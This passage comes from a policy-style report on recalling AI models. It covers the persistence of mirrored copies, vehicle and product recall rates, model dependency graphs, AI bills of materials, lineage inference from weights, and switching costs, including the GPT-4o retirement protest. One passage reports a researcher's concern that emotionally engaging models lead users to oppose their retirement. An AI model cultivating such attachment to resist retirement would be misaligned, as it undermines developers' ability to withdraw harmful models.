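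The evidence is better for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway removed from Hugging Face in August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of code that nobody was actively maintaining.

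By 7 September 2024 a community account was hosting a copy. A version of the account's Hugging Face page saved in November 2025 showed 2.36 million downloads. Hugging Face's default counter covers 30 days, so this is probably the number of requests in one month, more than a year after Runway removed its own copy. The figure has all the problems of download counts, but it shows that the model was still very easy to get.

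Other copies included hyliu's backup, an archive from ZXC172 (*stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*), and a mirror from flishh (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*). That makes at least four, all on the site Runway had used. Most have names close to the original, so these are only the copies that are easy to find.

Software that relied on Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address. The *Commit History* of JeffLiang and jbilcke-hf, a log of changes to one app, records a switch to a mirror because Runway's version was unavailable.

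More recent cases involve many models at once. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that in 2025, after Civitai, another site for sharing models, banned image generators that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The models therefore remained available despite the ban.

In 2026, 10a Labs reported that Hugging Face no longer carried the account Triangle104, which had published 936 compressed uncensored models. 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere, which is plausible because other accounts repackage many of the same models. But the 936 figure predates the removal, and 10a Labs gives no count from afterwards. To properly measure how many copies remain, someone would have to list an account's models before its removal and then search for each one by name and hash afterwards.

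Deletion is quite common. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) identified 33,870 models on Hugging Face that other models were built from, and 1,612 of them, almost 5%, had been deleted. The study could still identify the deleted models, presumably because models built from them were still online with their sources listed.

### Recalls of cars

Car makers have been recalling products for decades, and their regulators publish how many they reach. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires makers to report repairs after each recall. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula:

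*Completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100*

Subtracting scrapped and unavailable cars makes the completion rate quite different from one minus the residual share. Suppose a maker recalls 100,000 cars, subtracts 20,000 as scrapped or unavailable, and repairs 56,000. The completion rate is 56,000 out of 80,000, or 70%, although the maker has repaired only 56% of the cars it recalled. Subtracting scrapped cars is reasonable because they can't hurt anyone. But a downloaded model that the developer can't reach still works. If a developer subtracted those copies, it could report 100% completion while most copies were still running.

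Major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the cars they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarterly report, more than a year after repairs became available. The annual figure ranged from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for recalls between 2012 and 2022.

Recall completion rates fall sharply as cars age. For recalls between 2018 and 2022, the completion rate was 84.1% when the oldest car in the recall was at most three years old. For older cars, the 2025 report's summary table gives 34.2% at ages four to nine and 62.6% at ten or more. Those two labels are almost certainly swapped, because the report's text and its figures by model year show completion falling with age. Earlier figures from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, also fall, from 83% for newer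 cars to 44% for cars aged five to ten, and lower still after that.

NHTSA explains that newer cars go back to dealers for servicing, and the dealers know who bought them. Older cars change hands, and the maker loses track of the owner. Up to 30% of the unrepaired cars in older recalls have a new owner or address each year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its letters.

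More recalled cars get repaired when makers have better contact details for the owners. At certain points in their campaigns, some makers found that cars with an owner's phone number on file had twice the completion rate of those without one. In Virginia, a toll-road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders, and completion was eight to ten times higher than with other outreach. These results come from individual trials, mostly during the recall of Takata air bags, the largest in US history, and NHTSA admits that the field lacks peer-reviewed research on which messages work.

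When makers offered a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, about 80% of recalled cars got it, compared with about 50% when the repair took a year. Similarly, a developer that recalls a model before it has a replacement should probably expect fewer people to comply.

Inconvenience also deters owners, and about 40% of those in a 2018 survey gave it as their main reason for not getting a recall repair. Sending mechanics to people's homes raised completion significantly, while gift cards and rebates had mixed results. Some newer cars show recall notices on their screens and repeat them every week, but NHTSA doesn't yet give completion rates for them. The strongest measure was in Australia, which temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags. Makers there completed 99.9% of the recall.

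### Recalls of consumer products

Recalls of household goods are a closer match for downloaded files, because few people register products such as toasters. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed recall cases. But that rate includes goods still with manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are much easier to retrieve than goods in people's homes.

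The rate depends heavily on whether the company can contact buyers. Companies corrected 6% of products when they announced a recall only by press release, and 50% when they contacted buyers directly. Registria (2018) cites these as CPSC figures for 2013 to 2016, but it sells product registration services and so has an interest in the comparison. The gap may partly reflect the type of product, since a company is more likely to know who bought an expensive one.

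In a study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25% of the consumers thought to be using the products contacted the companies. It noted that correction rates probably underestimate how well notices work, since some people read a notice and decide to keep using the product more carefully. Companies' reporting is also incomplete. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three quarters of their required monthly progress reports.

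### Does the comparison hold for models?

The comparison to recalls works well for copies on devices with an update channel. The developer knows how many devices there are, can send a fix, and can see which ones have installed it. CrowdStrike could track the recovery of its Windows sensors in 2024 because it had records of its customers and its software connected to its servers. Licensed copies resemble new cars, because the developer has each customer's name and a reason to stay in touch.

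Unlike a car, a publicly downloaded model has no serial number or registered owner, and anyone who has it can make ten more copies overnight. Drivers generally want a safe air bag, but someone who downloaded a model to write malware does not want it fixed. A recall would mostly reach the people least likely to cause harm, so even a 90% completion rate could leave the most dangerous copies in use.

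A developer could create something like an ownership register by requiring people to log in and accept terms before downloading a model. The developer could then contact them about a fault, which many firms would want to know about. But the register would cover only people who download from the official page, and LLaMA's weights leaked in about a week despite a stricter system.

If there is no register of copies, the nearest precedent is a product recall announced by press release, where companies corrected about 6% of products. I would not use that figure as a forecast, because an AI developer can do some things that a manufacturer can't.

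Many programs download a model from Hugging Face every time they start, so removing the official page stops them until someone points them to a mirror. A developer can also ask the sites and accounts that pass copies on to stop. 10a Labs argues that because three accounts made half of the compressed versions it counted, changes at those accounts would affect more copies than removing the originals one by one. This would still work only where sites and accounts cooperate, and there is no one to ask when copies spread by torrent.

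Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how far a recall would reach in each place the weights will be stored. For cloud partners and licensed customers, it can list every holder and run a drill in which each one deletes a test file and confirms the deletion. For devices, it can measure the share that installed the last update within a week. For a public release, it can count the mirrors and compressed versions of its previous model that appeared in the first day, week and month. Those counts would indicate how soon it would be too late to withdraw the new model.

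## Mapping the systems that depend on a model

A recall deals with copies of the model itself, but developers also adapt existing models into new ones, and companies build models into their products. Withdrawing a model can therefore break models and products that its original developer has never heard of. To estimate that damage before release, the developer needs a map of these dependencies.

These maps are usually dependency graphs. Each node is a dataset, model or product, and each link means that someone built one node from another. In *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), every asset *a* has a type, *T(a)*, which is dataset, model or application, and a set, *D(a)*, of the assets needed to build it. For example, the set for the image generator Stable Diffusion contains the image collection LAION-5B. The set for Stable Diffusion Reimagine, an image-editing tool,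 contains Stable Diffusion.

*D(a)* looks back to what an asset came from. Withdrawal affects whatever came afterwards, so the useful measures run the other way:

- Direct dependents are the assets that have the model in their own set *D*.
- Total descendants are the direct dependents, everything people built from those, and so on to the end of every chain.
- Depth is the number of links in the longest chain below the model.
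- Concentration is the share of a graph that rests on one node. It could be the share of a model's descendants that came through one fine-tune, or the share of all products in a market that run on one model.

Suppose a base model has three fine-tunes, A, B and C, and A has four quantised copies. The base model then has three direct dependents, seven descendants and a depth of two. Fine-tune A and its copies make up five of the seven descendants, so A's maker is the most useful person to contact if the developer finds a fault.

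Real families can be similarly lopsided. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Granite had 18 direct dependents, 13 of them quantised copies and five of them fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had dependents of their own, but the other 128 of Granite's 146 descendants all came from those two. If IBM had counted only direct dependents, it would have found about 12% of the descendants.

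### Maps of public models

Bommasani and colleagues built their map by hand. In March 2023 it had 262 assets from 63 organisations: 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, with 356 links between them. Each asset has a card that records facts such as its licence, size and who may use it. Anyone can propose an addition, and a maintainer reviews it.

The map is small, but it includes products, which most later maps leave out. One of its chains runs from OpenAI's GPT-4 interface to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and from there to Microsoft Word. It also shows hubs, which are assets that many others directly depend on. The ChatGPT interface was already a hub, with products in several industries depending on it.

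Lineage studies cover far more models because researchers can collect the links automatically. A publisher on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in the metadata, the structured information on the model's page. Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for 1.86 million models and found 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. Each fine-tune in their analysis has one parent, so about 21% of the fine-tunes had a recorded grandparent and about 6% had a great-grandparent. Most recorded lines of fine-tuning are short, although a few families in the full dataset are nearly 40 generations deep.

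In the newest large study, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,556,240 models in February 2026. They searched each model's tags for a parent, then three other metadata fields if the tags listed none, and found one for 750,495 models, or about 29%. Some of the other 71% have no parent to record, because their developers trained them from scratch. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) also put the share of models with a recorded parent at under 30%.

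After removing faulty links, Wei and colleagues had a network of 685,139 models and 682,785 links. It split into 29,362 separate clusters, and the largest contained 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network. That cluster contains several families, since it includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which don't descend from one another. Separate families end up in one cluster when someone combines models from both. A more realistic size for a big family is 17,500 models, which the *Atlas* study gives for the cluster around Mistral-7B, a French language model.

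A few models have most of the dependents. Among models with at least five direct dependents, Wei and colleagues found that the number of models with *k* dependents is roughly proportional to *k* to the power −1.92. Models with 100 direct dependents are therefore about 83 times rarer than models with 10. The few models with very many dependents largely determine the average, so it is a poor estimate of how many any particular model has.

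Link counts can differ greatly between studies. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) gives 3.02 million links for a July 2025 snapshot of about 1.86 million models, more than four times as many as Wei and colleagues found in a later and larger snapshot. Differences in cleaning and counting may explain the gap, so comparing the two studies would be a risky way to measure growth.

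These lineage studies cover models but not the software that uses them. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) connects 12,180 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. It covers only shared code, so it misses most commercial products, which keep their code private.

### What a withdrawal does to each kind of dependent

Whether a descendant keeps working after its ancestor disappears depends on how people built it, and Wei and colleagues' categories help distinguish the cases. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights, so it can't run without the base model. A merge combines the weights of several models into one.

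| Kind of dependent | Number in Wei and colleagues' network | What happens after a withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product that calls a hosted model | Not covered | Stops, unless its maker has a fallback |
| Adapter | 270,177 | Works only where someone still has the base model |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | Keeps working, possibly with the original fault |
| Quantised copy | 124,908 | Keeps working, almost certainly with the original fault |
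| Merge | 14,455 | Keeps working, possibly with part of the original fault |

The counts for the different kinds, plus the 61,386 base models, add up to more than the number of models in the network, so some models probably belong to more than one category.

A developer should therefore use the map to count the dependents that would stop, which measures the disruption a withdrawal would cause, and the dependents that would keep running with the fault, which belong with the residual. Withdrawing the base model in the example would break none of its seven descendants, because each has its own weights. But all seven might still have the fault, and the developer would need to reach their makers or users.

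The *Atlas* study suggests using the map this way for bias. If a model has a known bias, the models descended from it may have it too, but they still need to be tested because further training can weaken or remove it.

### Bills of materials

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts in a product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) does the same for a program, and the US NSA (2026) describes it as a nested inventory or "list of ingredients". An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets.

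*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two main bill-of-materials formats. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, is an ISO standard. CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, is also a formal standard. Both were first designed for ordinary software and did not fully cover datasets and models, so their maintainers have been adding fields for AI.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued its first list of minimum elements for AI systems, which add to those of an ordinary software bill of materials. According to a summary by the news site CyberMaterial, the list covers models, datasets, software components, providers, licences and dependencies. The law firm Morgan Lewis' note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says the guidance is voluntary, but that following it could help a company meet some of its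 obligations under the EU AI Act.

On 29 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which changed the ordinary SBOM elements. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new elements replace a US list from 2021 and apply to all software, including AI software and software that customers use over a network. This last category includes many products that depend on a hosted model.

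Public models leave out much of the information these files need. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool reads a model's page, fills in a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and the highest was 68.7.

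Even 54 is generous, because every file got the full 20 points for basic structure, such as a version number. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) had any real content. About 39% of the files named a dataset and about 73% gave a licence. Erfan and colleagues did not tally whether files named a parent model, so a file could score well and still be useless for tracing a model family. A tool generated these files from public pages, and a company that writes its own could do better.

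Bills of materials are also hard to use for finding the products that depend on a model. A product's bill lists what went into it, so a hospital can use one to find out which models its software contains. To find out which products contain its model, a developer would have to collect and search the bills of all those products. Developers have no general right to their customers' bills or to those of their customers' customers. A regulator could collect the bills centrally, as EU financial supervisors do with banks' registers of technology suppliers.

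### Links that the maps miss

The parent field on Hugging Face is optional and nobody verifies it, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a method for checking the family trees of models. Hugging Face once organised volunteers to fill in missing parents by hand. Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have documentation that mentions automatic generation. The most distant descendants, which the original developer is least likely to know about, therefore tend to have the poorest records.

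Publishers also leave gaps in the record of how models are related. Laufer and colleagues could not treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as relatives because Alibaba published each as a separate base model. Wei and colleagues note that Qwen2 and Qwen3 are successive versions with no recorded link. A fault from shared training data could affect both versions.

Merges cause a different problem, because a merged model belongs to more than one family. If model C merges A and B, it descends from both, and adding the two families together counts it twice. When measuring depth, Laufer and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the first parent listed for each merged model. But if the fault is in the second parent, the resulting tree will not show that C is at risk.

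Developers sometimes train a new model on another model's outputs. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the Hugging Face study that measured downloads of quantised models, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. Under that definition, a model trained from scratch on ChatGPT's answers does not count as derived from ChatGPT, even if it has learned the same mistakes.

The largest gap is products that call a hosted model without saying so, since they have no weights to inspect and no page on Hugging Face. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about. Their example is the training data for GPT-4, which OpenAI chose not to disclose, but the term also fits a customer-service product whose maker doesn't name the model behind it.

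The developer of a hosted model can identify its direct customers from their accounts, but it can't easily see who depends on those customers. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it could have looked up its contracts with companies like Netlify and Notion, but it would have needed their help to find out which businesses relied on them. Similarly, OpenAI would need Microsoft's help to identify a law firm that drafts contracts in Word with Copilot.

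### Working out parents from the weights

If a model's publisher doesn't name its parent, comparing its weights with those of other models may still identify the parent. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and the child's neurons stay in the same order as its parent's. Models trained separately from scratch won't match in this way, even if they have the same design.

Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, predict which model from a list of possible parents a given model came from. One of their methods measures how similar the two networks are, after allowing for the changes that fine-tuning would make. The other trains a separate network to detect the relationship. Both work only if the true parent is on the list.

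*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) works without a list of parents. It estimates from the weights of a set of models how likely each is to be the parent of each other one, then uses a standard algorithm to find the best tree connecting them all. The method assumes that someone already knows whether each model came from general training or later specialisation. Since a tree allows only one parent per model, it can't represent a model made by merging several others.

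*modelDNA* handles merges directly. It reads samples of the weights from fixed positions instead of downloading whole models. For a model with 7 billion weights, the samples total 100 to 300 megabytes, or roughly 1% to 2% of a typical file. It uses constrained least squares to estimate the proportions in which mixing the candidate parents' samples best matches the merged model's. Its developers checked the results against merges with published recipes.

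It is hard to measure how often tools that identify a model's parent are right, because the true parent is often unknown. The benchmark for *modelDNA* uses only models whose publishers confirm the parent in their documentation. That is sensible, but someone who hides a model's origin may also alter its weights to avoid detection. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers showing that traces of a parent survive fine-tuning, merging or quantisation, but these traces survive deliberate disguise only in some cases.

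The *Atlas* study tested the easier task of predicting how a model was derived from a known parent, for instance by fine-tuning or quantisation. Predicting the most common derivation type among the parent's other children was right 80% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting the most common type overall. This helps decide which row of the table above a model belongs in, but it doesn't help find an unknown parent.

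Even a very accurate test would flag many unrelated models if run on a whole site. Suppose a million models have no listed parent, 5,000 of them descend from a certain base model, and a test gives the right answer 99% of the time. It would find 4,950 of the descendants but also wrongly flag 9,950 of the other 995,000 models, so only a third of the flagged models would be descendants. A developer can reduce this problem by first ruling out models that have a different design or were uploaded before the base model.

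All these methods need a model's weights to infer its parentage, so they can't show which products call a hosted model. The *Atlas* study notes that mapping hosted models would take new techniques that work from outputs or other evidence.

### Making the map before release

A new model has almost no dependents on release day, so the developer can start with the systems that depend on the previous model and ask which of them are likely to move to the new one.

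The developer of a hosted model can start with its own customer records. The developer of an open-weight model can start with the descendants declared on Hugging Face, then estimate how many are undeclared. Suppose the previous model has 1,000 declared descendants, and another 4,000 models have the same design but name no parent. The developer picks 200 of these at random, compares their weights with its own and finds that 50 are descendants. That suggests that about 25% of the 4,000, or 1,000 models, are undeclared descendants, for a total of about 2,000. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true total is probably between 1,760 and 2,240. This estimate excludes private copies.

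Next, the developer has to estimate how many dependents will move, which is where most of the error comes from. Wei and colleagues have some relevant evidence. For 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants, they looked at what other developers built on in the 90 days after each release. They counted new models built only on the released model (*X*), only on its parent (*Z*), or on both (*Y*), and calculated, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

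*Disruption index = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z)*

The index is 1 if everyone moved to the newer model and −1 if everyone stayed with its parent. The average was −0.53. If nobody built on both, that would mean about 24% built on the newer model and 76% on the parent.

This probably understates how many dependents would move to a developer's next flagship. Most models in the study were adaptations of someone else's model, and people have less reason to switch to those. The study also leaves out changes such as Qwen2 to Qwen3, because no recorded link connects those models. With a hosted model, the developer can force the move, as OpenAI briefly did when it replaced GPT-4o.

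If a developer keeps the old model running, customers will move to the new one more slowly, and those still using the old model would be unaffected if the developer had to withdraw the new one. The map should therefore have two versions, one with the old model still available and one without it.

A map of the systems that depend on the previous model can't show new kinds of use. If the old model could only write text and the new one can operate a computer, some of the systems that depend on the new model will be products that nobody could have built before. The developer can look for these products among the companies testing the model before launch, but those companies will be few and may not be typical.

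The developer can best check the method by trying it on an earlier release. It can take version 1's dependents on the day it released version 2, use them to predict version 2's dependents six months later, and compare the prediction with the actual number. If the prediction was 400 and the actual number was 700, the developer should expect errors of at least that size for version 3. One comparison is not enough to set an upper limit on the error, since a model that becomes a hub can have many times the expected number of dependents.

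What the dependent systems do also matters more than how many there are, because a count gives a hobby project and a hospital's triage system the same weight. Before launch, a developer can ask its largest customers, and any in health care, finance or public services, what the model would do in their product, who depends on that product, and what would happen in the first hour without the model. A few dozen calls would not cover every dependent system, but they would reach the ones most likely to make a developer hesitate to shut the model off.

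## Switching costs and lock-in

A developer can ask customers what would happen in their first hour without a model. After that, each customer has to move to another model or stop doing the work. High switching costs make losing the model more damaging for customers, so the developer has more reason to hesitate to withdraw it. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs are so high that a whole market keeps using a technology its users would rather give up.

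### What one firm has to redo

Suppose the developer in the earlier example withdraws the model that answers the retailer's complaints, and the retailer moves to a model from another company. The table lists the work involved in switching, with invented figures.

| What the retailer redoes | How to price it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, the written instructions for the model | Hours of rewriting × pay | 30 prompts × 4 hours × $80 = $9,600 |
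| Tests of the new model's answers | Hours of checking × pay | 100 hours × $40 = $4,000 |
| Fine-tuning on past complaints | Training fee + engineers' time | $6,000 + 50 hours × $80 = $10,000 |
| Contract | Legal and security review | 30 hours × $150 = $4,500 |
| Staff habits | Training time × pay | 60 people × 3 hours × $30 = $5,400 |
| Lost quality | Extra work until the new model does as well as the old one | 200 complaints × $8 × 6 months = $9,600 |

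The total is $43,100. Moving to another model from the same developer would avoid most of the contract cost, but the retailer would still have to repeat the fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning it paid for changed only the old model's weights.

This total assumes the old model keeps running during the move. If it stops tonight and the move takes three weeks, the retailer also has no complaints service for three weeks, which could easily cost more than everything in the table.

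Preparation can make moving to a new model much faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025), a case study from the software company Tursio, reports that the company's first move took a couple of months. Its engineers then developed a procedure in which they run a fixed set of tests on the new model, rewrite only the prompts that fail, and repeat until every test passes. Then they check that the customer's existing work still runs properly. Tursio says this cut a move to a couple of weeks. This is one company's account of its own method, but it is a reason to ask customers whether they already have such tests.

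Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured the work across thousands of projects on GitHub. He looked for changes to code that moved a project off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired, and compared the dates with the official shutdown dates. The amount of new code depended on what the project did with the model:

| Type of application | Projects' changes studied | Median lines added |
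| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 6 |
| Uses agents or tools | 506 | 63 |
| Looks up documents to answer questions | 307 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 693 |

The fine-tuning figure is the least certain. Two people checked a sample of the changes by hand, and the three heavier types had medians between 224 and 411 lines among the changes they confirmed. A product built around an agent still clearly takes more work to move than one that only sends prompts.

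Counting changed lines of code leaves out most of the retailer's switching costs. Changing a model's name may take one line, but checking the new model's answers takes weeks. Only 4.5% of programmers' descriptions of their changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, which checks that existing features still work. Some programmers may have tested without mentioning it, but many probably didn't test, so their switching costs may look low partly because they skipped that work.

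### Estimating switching costs from prices

Pricing each task customer by customer is slow. *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs* (Shy, 2002) uses only the prices and market shares of competing brands. Shy tested the method on Israeli mobile phones and Finnish bank deposits.

Suppose model A costs $25 a month and has 60 million users, while model B costs $20 and has 40 million. B's developer takes in 20 × 40 = $800 million a month. A's users would switch only if B's price plus their switching cost, *S_A*, came to less than $25. To win them all, B's developer would have to charge just under 25 − *S_A*, and it would then serve all 100 million people.

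Shy assumes that A charges as much as it can without making this price cut worthwhile for B. At that point B earns the same either way:

*20 × 40 = (25 − S_A) × 100*

This gives *S_A* = 17. The general formula, with *p* for price and *N* for number of users, is:

*S_A = p_A − p_B × N_B ÷ (N_A + N_B)*

Swapping A and B in the formula gives a switching cost of 20 − 25 × 60 ÷ 100 = $5 for B's users. A's users therefore seem to face a much higher cost of leaving, $17.

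Salies (2012), in *Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model*, arrives at the same formula but points out that the example doesn't fit Shy's theory. If both groups of users face the same switching cost, as the theory assumes, the larger firm should charge the lower price, but in the example it charges more. Salies extends the theory to cover such cases by allowing the two costs to differ. He also cites laboratory experiments that found only weak support for Shy's account of how firms set prices.

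The estimates can still be informative when products are similar. Takalo (2020), in *Switching Costs in the Finnish Retail Deposit Market*, found costs of 200 to nearly 1,400 euros per customer at the main Finnish banks. The highest was at a banking group whose loyalty bonuses customers can't take to a rival, as one would expect. But Magnani, Manenti and Valbonesi (2020), in *Measuring Switching Costs in the Italian Residential Electricity Market*, note that the method counts anything that keeps people from the cheaper offer as a switching cost, including not knowing about it. The method also assigns the same cost to every customer of a firm, so the estimate would be $17 for both a hobbyist and a hospital.

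The method fits AI models worse than it fits bank accounts or electricity, for several reasons:

- **Quality differs.** Shy assumes identical products. Salies lets users value one product more, and if both groups in the example face the same underlying cost, it works out at $11, with A's model worth $6 a month more to everyone. Someone who stays with A because it is better would have to accept a worse model after a withdrawal, but that loss is different from the work of moving.
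- **Models cost money to run.** The calculation above ignores the developers' costs. If serving each user costs $10 a month, the same reasoning gives $11 for A's users and $1 for B's.
- **The billing period changes the answer.** Annual prices of $300 and $240 give $204 and $60, and nothing in the formula shows whether a month or a year is the right period.
- **Many customers use both models.** The formula needs each customer to belong to one firm.

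Timing is an even bigger problem for a release decision. Salies notes that the method works only once prices and market shares exist, and an unreleased model has no market share.

### How often people change models

Surveys suggest that people readily try several AI models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed people who use chat assistants and found that only 17.6% used a single one, and that 14 of the 45 Claude users had switched to Claude. It infers that switching costs are low. But the respondents were unusually comfortable with technology, and someone who uses three assistants may still depend on one of them for a particular job.

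*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers models from many developers, commonly use several models at once. Some new models mostly drew users away from competing models, while others mostly brought in new use. But firms that buy through OpenRouter have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than other firms.

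Large companies seem much less willing to leave a supplier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It concludes that companies usually add suppliers and rarely replace them. That could explain how OpenAI's share of company spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025 even though few teams left. A team can keep its old products on OpenAI's models and build its new ones on Anthropic's, so spending shares can change quickly without any existing product switching provider.

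Kim's data on retired models are more useful here because these projects had to move. Among changes that named the replacement, only 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Most stayed with the company that had retired their model. If one model has a fault, customers can move to its successor fairly easily. If the fault affects all of a developer's models, most customers would have to change providers, which few of these projects did.

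Kim also found that an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median was 39 days after it. That doesn't mean 82% of the products broke. Among the late changes that the two checkers confirmed, 40% were repairs to working products, 45% looked like planned changes and the rest were tidying up. Some products may not have been in active use.

Longer notice seems to help. Kim estimates that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late move by roughly 60% to 65%. With Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves were late, compared with about 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants interface. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the Assistants interface meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. OpenAI also gave 183 days' notice for one preview model, and 97% of those moves were still late. A withdrawal for safety reasons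 may come with no notice, as with Fable 5, so these figures probably understate the disruption it would cause.

Two signs that customers are ready were unreliable. Projects with an abstraction layer, which is code that lets a product call different models through one connection, were about as likely to move late as the others. Kim concludes that the layer still makes the repair smaller, but projects with one added a median of 20 lines, compared with eight for those without, perhaps because they were bigger products. Experience didn't seem to reduce late moves either. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner. With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large learning effect.

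Some products failed without showing an error. In an app for identifying dog breeds, the error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" whenever the model failed to respond. A developer who counted complaints after withdrawing a model would underestimate the harm from failures like this.

### Why GPT-4o came back

The ChatGPT users who protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o faced almost none of the switching costs in the retailer's table. They had no code to change or contract to sign, and the new model was in the same app. They still got the old model back, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how GPT models respond to vulnerable users, reports that the restoration was temporary and for paying users.

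Part of the switching cost was work that users had already done. According to Lai, people had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks, writing prompts that suited it and building routines around its answers. Some ran businesses this way. Neither a payment record nor Shy's formula would show that work.

Other users had lost a companion, and about 6% of the posts Lai studied expressed both attachment to the model and dependence on it for work. Attachment has no obvious price, because a firm can pay an engineer to rewrite a prompt but can't pay someone to make GPT-5 feel like GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers this attachment a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a developer found a serious fault in such a model, some of the people most exposed to the fault might also be among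 the most opposed to withdrawing the model.

The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, about six months after restoring it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch users who had chosen GPT-4o to another model partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic. High switching costs therefore did not lock OpenAI in permanently, but six months would be a long delay if a company were withdrawing a model because it was harming people.

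### How a whole market gets stuck

A customer's switching costs can depend on other customers' choices as well as its own prompts, staff and habits, because a popular model attracts more tools, trained staff and fixes. Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how this effect can let chance events lock a market into one technology. An earlier version, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, sets out the model step by step.

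Suppose law firms and hospitals are choosing between models A and B. A law firm gets a benefit of 10 from A and 7 from B. A hospital gets 5 from A and 10 from B. Each existing user of a model adds 0.4 to the benefit that the next user gets from it. Organisations choose one at a time, each equally likely to be a law firm or a hospital, and keep the model they choose.

With *N_A* users of A and *N_B* users of B, a law firm gets 10 + 0.4 × *N_A* from A and 7 + 0.4 × *N_B* from B. It chooses B, against its own preference, when:

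*7 + 0.4 × N_B > 10 + 0.4 × N_A*

Moving the user numbers to one side gives 0.4 × (*N_B* − *N_A*) > 3, so *N_B* − *N_A* > 7.5. Law firms give up on A once B is at least eight users ahead. For hospitals the gap in preference is 5, and 5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5, so they give up on B once A is at least 13 ahead. In general:

*Lead that locks in the market = strength of preference for the other technology ÷ benefit that each extra user adds*

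Until one model gets far enough ahead to change their choices, law firms choose A and hospitals choose B, and the gap between the models moves up and down like a tally of coin tosses. If B gets eight adopters ahead, law firms choose it too, and its lead grows with every new adopter.

Lock-in takes 104 choices on average in this example. B wins 62% of the time, because law firms have the weaker preference and give way sooner. A wins the other 38%, even though B would be the better choice if one model had to serve everyone, since B's starting benefits for one law firm and one hospital add up to 17 and A's to 15. The order in which organisations happen to arrive decides the outcome, without any of them making a mistake.

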